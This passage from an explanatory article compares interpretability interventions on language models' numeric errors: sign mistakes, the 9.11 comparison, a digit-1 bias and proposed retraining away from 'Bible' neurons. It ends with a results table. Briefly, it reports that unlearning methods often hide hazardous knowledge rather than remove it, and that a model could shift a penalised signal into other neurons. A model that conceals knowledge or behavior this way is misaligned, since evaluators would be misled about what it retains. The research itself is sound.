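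The other reason is redundancy. Fifteen of Phi-4's MLP layers pushed towards the written sign in determinants, and the two that the researchers changed supplied only 19% of the total push from MLP layers. Replacing the outputs of all fifteen with their averages lowered the lead by a mean of only 1.34 logits. Other parts of the model apparently compensated for the loss, so no small group of layers was essential.

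Much stronger interventions flipped some of Phi-4's incorrect signs. Setting α = 12 at a single layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors and 29 of 40 integration errors. But in the integration problems, the average push was larger than any of the model's leads for one sign over the other, so it would have overridden almost any choice of sign. The researchers also chose a separate α for each solution based on its response to weaker interventions, which flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors.

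The intervention flipped a larger share of minus signs in Llama, the clearest case of layers that strengthen either sign, than in Qwen, the clearest case of layers with a fixed push towards minus. This does not fit well with Agarwal and colleagues' suggestion that layers with a fixed push are easier to change. The size of the lead is a better but incomplete guide. In a batch of 10 integration errors, Qwen's median lead was 17.3, yet the intervention flipped 40% of its wrong minus signs in the test set.

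For the 9.11 error, the corresponding quantity is Δ, the difference between the logits for "11" and "8". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy of 55% on Transluce's questions would be consistent with Δ being near zero on many of them. If so, a modest shift could correct many answers, but the same method might fail on a model that makes the mistake with a larger Δ.

### Suppressing a preference for the digit 1

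A second test of suppression concerns the digit 1. In many collections of numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones, a pattern called Benford's law. The expected share of numbers that begin with digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which gives about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found the same pattern in a large collection of training text. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose answers contained all ten digits equally often. The models wrote small digits too often, and in Mistral-7B the first wrong digit in an answer was especially likely to be small.

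They traced the preference to MLP neurons in late layers and switched off the 0.01% that most strongly favored 1, about a tenth of the share that Transluce switched off. They switched these neurons off only while the model was writing a digit, to limit the damage to everything else. In one example, a model solving 366k + 9029 = 14885 answered 161 with the neurons on and 16, the correct answer, with them off.

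Such corrections were rare. Across four models and four tasks, the method corrected between 0.18% and 5.05% of the answers, while overall accuracy changed by between −1.42 and +1.34 percentage points. The share of answers that it broke follows from these figures:

answers broken = answers corrected − change in accuracy

For Qwen2.5-7B on linear equations, the method corrected 5.05% of the answers and changed 0.68% from right to wrong, a net gain of 4.37 percentage points. On average across all 16 combinations of model and task, it corrected 2.0% of the answers and changed 1.8% from right to wrong.

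Shao and colleagues treat the corrections as evidence that the preference for small digits causes errors, but they acknowledge that the method may damage correct answers. This evidence is weak when the numbers of corrected and broken answers are so close, because an untargeted disturbance could produce the same balance. In Qu and Gomes's study of word problems, doubling random attention heads corrected about a fifth of the errors.

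The method reduced the preference. When Mistral-7B had to calculate roots to the nearest whole number, the share of 1s in its output fell from 21.64% to 10.70%, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 0.93% to 0.85%. The method only changed the digits in the model's wrong answers, because the model still could not calculate the roots.

### Retraining a model to avoid its Bible neurons

Switching neurons off whenever a model runs could damage its answers to questions that depend on those neurons. Press coverage in 2026 of Silico, a tool from Goodfire, described another approach, retraining the model to do mathematics without using its "Bible" neurons. Ideally, the model would keep its knowledge of the Bible and lose only the effect on numbers.

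Goodfire advertises Silico as a way to find and remove misleading influences on a model's predictions and to shape the model's training, but the Silico page gives no results for number comparison. No one appears to have published an experiment on the proposal.

One way to carry it out would be to add a penalty during fine-tuning:

total loss = loss on mathematics questions + λ × activity of the Bible neurons on those questions

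The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. A model could lower the penalty by moving the same signal into neurons without biblical labels, which would leave the cause of the error in place. The training questions would also have to include pairs such as 9.1 and 9.11, where the longer number is larger.

Researchers could instead switch the Bible neurons off during fine-tuning and back on afterwards. Llama could not learn to use the neurons while they were off. But it learned its existing errors before the fine-tuning, so the neurons might push it towards 9.11 again once they were back on.

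Choosing the neurons by their labels is also risky. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its automatic label, from the same database that Transluce used, does not mention John. A search for biblical labels could miss such a neuron, and suppressing it could affect an answer about computer security.

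Retraining can also hide a behavior without removing its source. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a companion article by the same researchers, reports that most of the methods tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide that knowledge instead. The retrained model would therefore need tests with new wordings to check whether the association with verses reappears.

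Even a large improvement might come from the fine-tuning itself rather than from avoiding the Bible neurons. In *LLMs Know More about Numbers than They Can Say*, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on numbers in mixed notation from 55% to 96%. To isolate the neurons' effect, researchers would have to compare the retrained model with two others fine-tuned on the same questions, one without a penalty and one with the penalty applied to random neurons.

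### The interventions compared

The next table compares the main interventions on the five tests. Fine-tuning has the best results, but it does not suppress any particular association. The study also tested it on mixed notation instead of pairs like 9.8 and 9.11. The correct answer was sometimes the first number and sometimes the second, so a model could not do well by always choosing the same position.

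| Intervention | New examples | Opposite answers | Other abilities | Rewording | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce: Bible-verse neurons off | Accuracy rose from 55% to 76% | Not measured | Not measured | Two templates, combined score | Not measured |
| Sandoval: attention copied from a working prompt | Corrected one of two failing pairs | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
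| Sandoval: eight neurons changed | Failed on the original question | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*: ordinary fine-tuning | Average accuracy rose from 57% to 92% | Passed for position | Not measured | Not measured | Improved all seven models |
| Qu and Gomes: 134 attention heads doubled | Corrected 51% of errors, but unclear whether on new problems | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Smaller gains in two models |
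| Shao and colleagues: neurons for the digit 1 off | Corrected 2.0% of answers and broke 1.8% | Not measured separately | Not measured | Not measured | Small effects in four models |
| Agarwal and colleagues: push towards minus reversed | Flipped 4% to 93% of minus signs in wrong solutions | Failed in most models | Not measured | Not measured | Flipped many signs in four of five models |
| Retraining to avoid Bible neurons | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
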